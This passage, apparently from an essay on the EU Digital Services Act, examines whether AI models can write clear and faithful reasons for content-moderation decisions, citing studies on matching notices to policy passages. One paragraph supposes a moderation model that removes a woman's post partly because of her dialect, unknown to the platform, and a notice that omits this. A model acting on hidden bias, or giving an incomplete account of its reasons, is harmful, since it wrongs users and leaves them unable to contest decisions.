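The assistants also often disagreed about which of 124 passages from TikTok's policies a statement referred to. When Esser and Spanakis gave the same task to language models, GPT-4o picked the assistants' best match 40% of the time and GPT-4.1 25% of the time, while a simple keyword search picked it 58% of the time. Newer models might do better, but some statements were so vague that several passages fitted. A model that expands such a statement into a fluent explanation may have to guess which rule the platform applied.

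In *LLMs to the Rescue*, Aspromonte, Ferraris and colleagues (2024) built a system that writes such explanations. For each of 7,000 statements from Booking.com, LinkedIn and Reddit, a search program found related passages in the platform's terms and guidelines. A language model then cut these down to the relevant parts and, in a separate step, wrote an explanation with examples of what the rule forbids. The researchers tested the system with each of two models. Three experts rated a sample from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, coherence and readability. Average scores ranged from 3.8 to 5.0 across platforms, models and criteria.

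The system received these scores without access to any of the moderated posts, because the database doesn't include them. "Accuracy" here meant keeping the relevant information from the platform's terms, so the experts were not judging whether the post broke the rule or why the platform had removed it. Aspromonte and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't explain why a platform objected to a particular post. Their results show that models can make rules easier to understand, and that experts can rate an explanation highly even when the model that wrote it had no information about the post.

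Such a system might still help the woman more than her tailored notice did. If it quoted the hate speech rule with its exception, she could apply the rule to her own post. But the system could drop the exception when it shortens the rule. The experts rated the shortened passages slightly less accurate than the finished explanations, and the researchers suspect that shortening loses information.

### Clear reasons and real reasons

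Article 17 requires clear reasons. It also requires some faithfulness, because the platform has to state the facts and the rule it "relied on". A platform that removed a post for criticizing an advertiser but told the user it was removed as spam would break this requirement, even if the notice was clear.

It is harder to say what a platform relied on when a model made the decision. Suppose the woman's dialect tipped the model towards removal without anyone at the platform knowing. On a narrow reading, the platform relied on the slur and the hate speech rule, and the dialect's influence was a malfunction. On a broader reading, a platform that lets a model decide also relies on whatever influences the model's decision, so a notice that omits the dialect is incomplete.

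The law aims to let users contest decisions effectively, which favours the broader reading, since the woman can't challenge a bias she doesn't know about. But platforms only have to be as precise as is reasonably possible, and no current method can reliably extract all of a model's reasons. The law is probably best read as requiring clear reasons that are faithful as far as the platform can reasonably discover what influenced the model. Under that reading, a platform that could run the woman's post 100 times in each of two dialects would have a weak excuse for not knowing that dialect mattered.

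This interpretation would also limit the use of a second model to write the notice, since its account of which facts the first model relied on can only be a guess. Stating that the platform used automated means wouldn't solve the problem, because the woman would learn that a machine was involved but not what it got wrong.
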